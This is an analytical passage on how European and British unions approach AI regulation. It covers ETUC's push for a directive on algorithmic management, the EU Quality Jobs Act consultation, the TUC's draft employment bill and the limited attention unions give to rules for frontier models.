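The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which brings together national union federations from across Europe, wants a separate directive on algorithmic management. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. A directive is an EU law that each member state has to write into its own legislation.

ETUC (2025) set out the main demands in November 2025. Employers would have to disclose which AI systems they use, how they work and what effects they have. Unions would take part in decisions to introduce these systems, and workers could challenge and overturn automated decisions. ETUC's *The EU needs a Dedicated Directive on Algorithmic Management and AI* adds that the law should prevent job displacement and deskilling.

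Existing EU law leaves gaps in the protection of workers. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), notes that the platform work directive provides safeguards against automated management only for people who work through platforms such as delivery apps. An ETUC official, Jarc, told Euronews (2025) that the technology was already a reality for millions of workers "but it's not being regulated". That is slightly too strong, since data protection law applies and the AI Act has banned most emotion recognition at work since February 2025. But neither law gives a union the right to bargain before an employer buys an AI system.

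About 42 per cent of EU workers are subject to algorithmic management, and researchers expect this to reach 55.5 per cent within five years, according to ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of 'algorithmic management' systems*. The European Parliament has asked the Commission for a directive. industriAll Europe, an ETUC affiliate that represents seven million manufacturing, mining and energy workers, supports the directive. It reports automated dismissals and invasive surveillance among its members.

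The Commission has taken up the subject in its planned Quality Jobs Act. In July 2026 it began a second round of consultation, with algorithmic management as one of five areas (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). In August it still planned to publish a proposal before the end of the year, but according to Angene's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (2026), it had not decided whether to propose one directive or several, or whether to include new measures in every area. The consultation could therefore end without a directive for ETUC.

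None of these demands would change how a company trains or tests a frontier model. ETUC comes closest when it warns of "dependency risk" because American companies dominate the AI market and concentrate wealth and power. This concern is about economic sovereignty, and a European company would resolve it even if its safety practices were poor.

The European Public Service Union (EPSU), another ETUC affiliate, went a little further by signing EDRi's letter against any delay to the AI Act, so it in effect defended the duties on general-purpose models as well as the workplace rules. But EPSU was one of 43 signatories, and the letter concentrates on fundamental rights and consumer protection. EPSU's signature is about as strong a commitment as the AFL-CIO Tech Institute's endorsement of the Pro-Human Declaration, and weaker than Randi Weingarten's call for a pause.

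The EU has a fund of the kind that American unions want for workers who lose their jobs. The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers helps pay for retraining and job searches after large layoffs, normally of at least 200 people, and since 2021 its rules have explicitly covered automation. But in 2024 the EU cut the fund's ceiling from €186 million a year to €30 million, in 2018 prices. If 100,000 people lost their jobs to AI in one year, the entire fund would provide €300 each, roughly a fiftieth of what even the short version of support would cost for the same number of American workers.

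ETUC wants workers to get help before they are laid off. It has asked for a directive on "just transition", under which employers would have to anticipate change and manage it with unions, and for free training during working hours. Workers would hold these rights against their employers, so the rights would not depend on the size of a fund. But frontier developers would pay only for their own staff.

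### The United Kingdom

Britain's union federation, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), went further than ETUC by drafting its own bill. The *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*, published in April 2024, would make employers assess the risks of an AI system before using it for important decisions such as hiring and dismissal. They would have to consult workers, keep a register of the systems they use, explain decisions to the people affected and let a human reconsider those decisions. The bill would also ban emotion recognition that harms workers.

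The TUC's position is easier to judge than the AFL-CIO's because the TUC has published a draft bill, while the AFL-CIO has announced a federal bill but not published its text. The TUC's draft places duties on employers and does not regulate the training of frontier models. A British company that trained a dangerous model would have obligations under the bill only towards its own staff and job applicants.

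The technology trade association techUK sat on the committee that advised the TUC on the draft, though this did not commit it to the result. It represents more than 1,000 companies and supported the previous Conservative government's 2023 plan to leave AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection. Under that plan, the medicines regulator would oversee a hospital's diagnostic software, but no regulator would clearly be responsible for a general-purpose model before it was put to a particular use. The plan therefore suits businesses that use AI, but does less to address the case for frontier rules.

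Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised to fill that gap with binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, the government said it would seek to legislate, but it has not introduced a bill. In late 2026 Andy Burnham's government put his proposed global pact on human control of AI ahead of domestic legislation.

This order is defensible because most frontier developers are American, so a British law alone might lead them to delay releases in Britain without changing how they build their models. The EU is also renewing its push for a global pact, hoping that the midterm results have weakened President Trump's resistance, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. But the EU already has a law to enforce while it negotiates. If the talks fail, Britain will have only voluntary arrangements, such as the access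 that developers give its AI Security Institute to test their models.

The UK would still need a bill after an international agreement, because British courts do not enforce treaties directly and Parliament would have to turn any duties on developers into domestic law. An agreement may make a British bill easier to defend, but waiting for one postpones the point at which techUK and the TUC have to take positions on an actual text.

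### Whether consultation rights change what unions ask for

Unlike American unions, European unions have a formal right to be consulted on social policy laws. Article 154 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the Commission to consult unions and employers twice before proposing such a law, first on whether to act and then on what to propose. If this right broadened unions' interests, one would expect the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) to have been among the first federations to take a position on frontier models.

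Unions' right to be consulted seems, if anything, to have drawn their attention away from frontier AI safety. The right applies to employment law, whereas the AI Act is based mainly on the EU's powers over its internal market, so the Commission had to consult unions on algorithmic management but not on model evaluations. A union naturally assigns its few specialists to the questions it is formally invited to answer. ETUC (2026) adopted its reply to the first consultation at an extraordinary meeting of its executive committee, and industriAll Europe sent its own 18-page reply.

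The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body in which workers have their own group, is another channel for unions. In March 2026, it adopted an opinion on AI that also addressed work.

European unions may also have left frontier models alone because the AI Act already covered them, or because their members care more about software that sets shifts. The British case supports the second explanation. The TUC had no treaty right to consultation and no frontier law to rely on, yet it still wrote a bill about the workplace. Members' priorities are therefore the most likely common cause in all three places, with consultation rights at most reinforcing them.

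The right to consultation has not protected workplace rules particularly well. The omnibus delayed the AI Act's rules on hiring and workforce software, and because the omnibus, like the Act, was an internal market law, the Commission did not have to hold the two rounds of consultation. ETUC is therefore negotiating for a new directive while employers have an extra 16 months before the existing rules bind them.

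Weingarten of the AFT, the union leader who has taken the strongest position on frontier development, works in a country that gives unions no such right. Her contact with AI companies and a safety group probably mattered more. If the Commission wanted European unions' views on frontier models, the easiest step would be to appoint unions to the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which the AI Office already briefs on incidents and enforcement.
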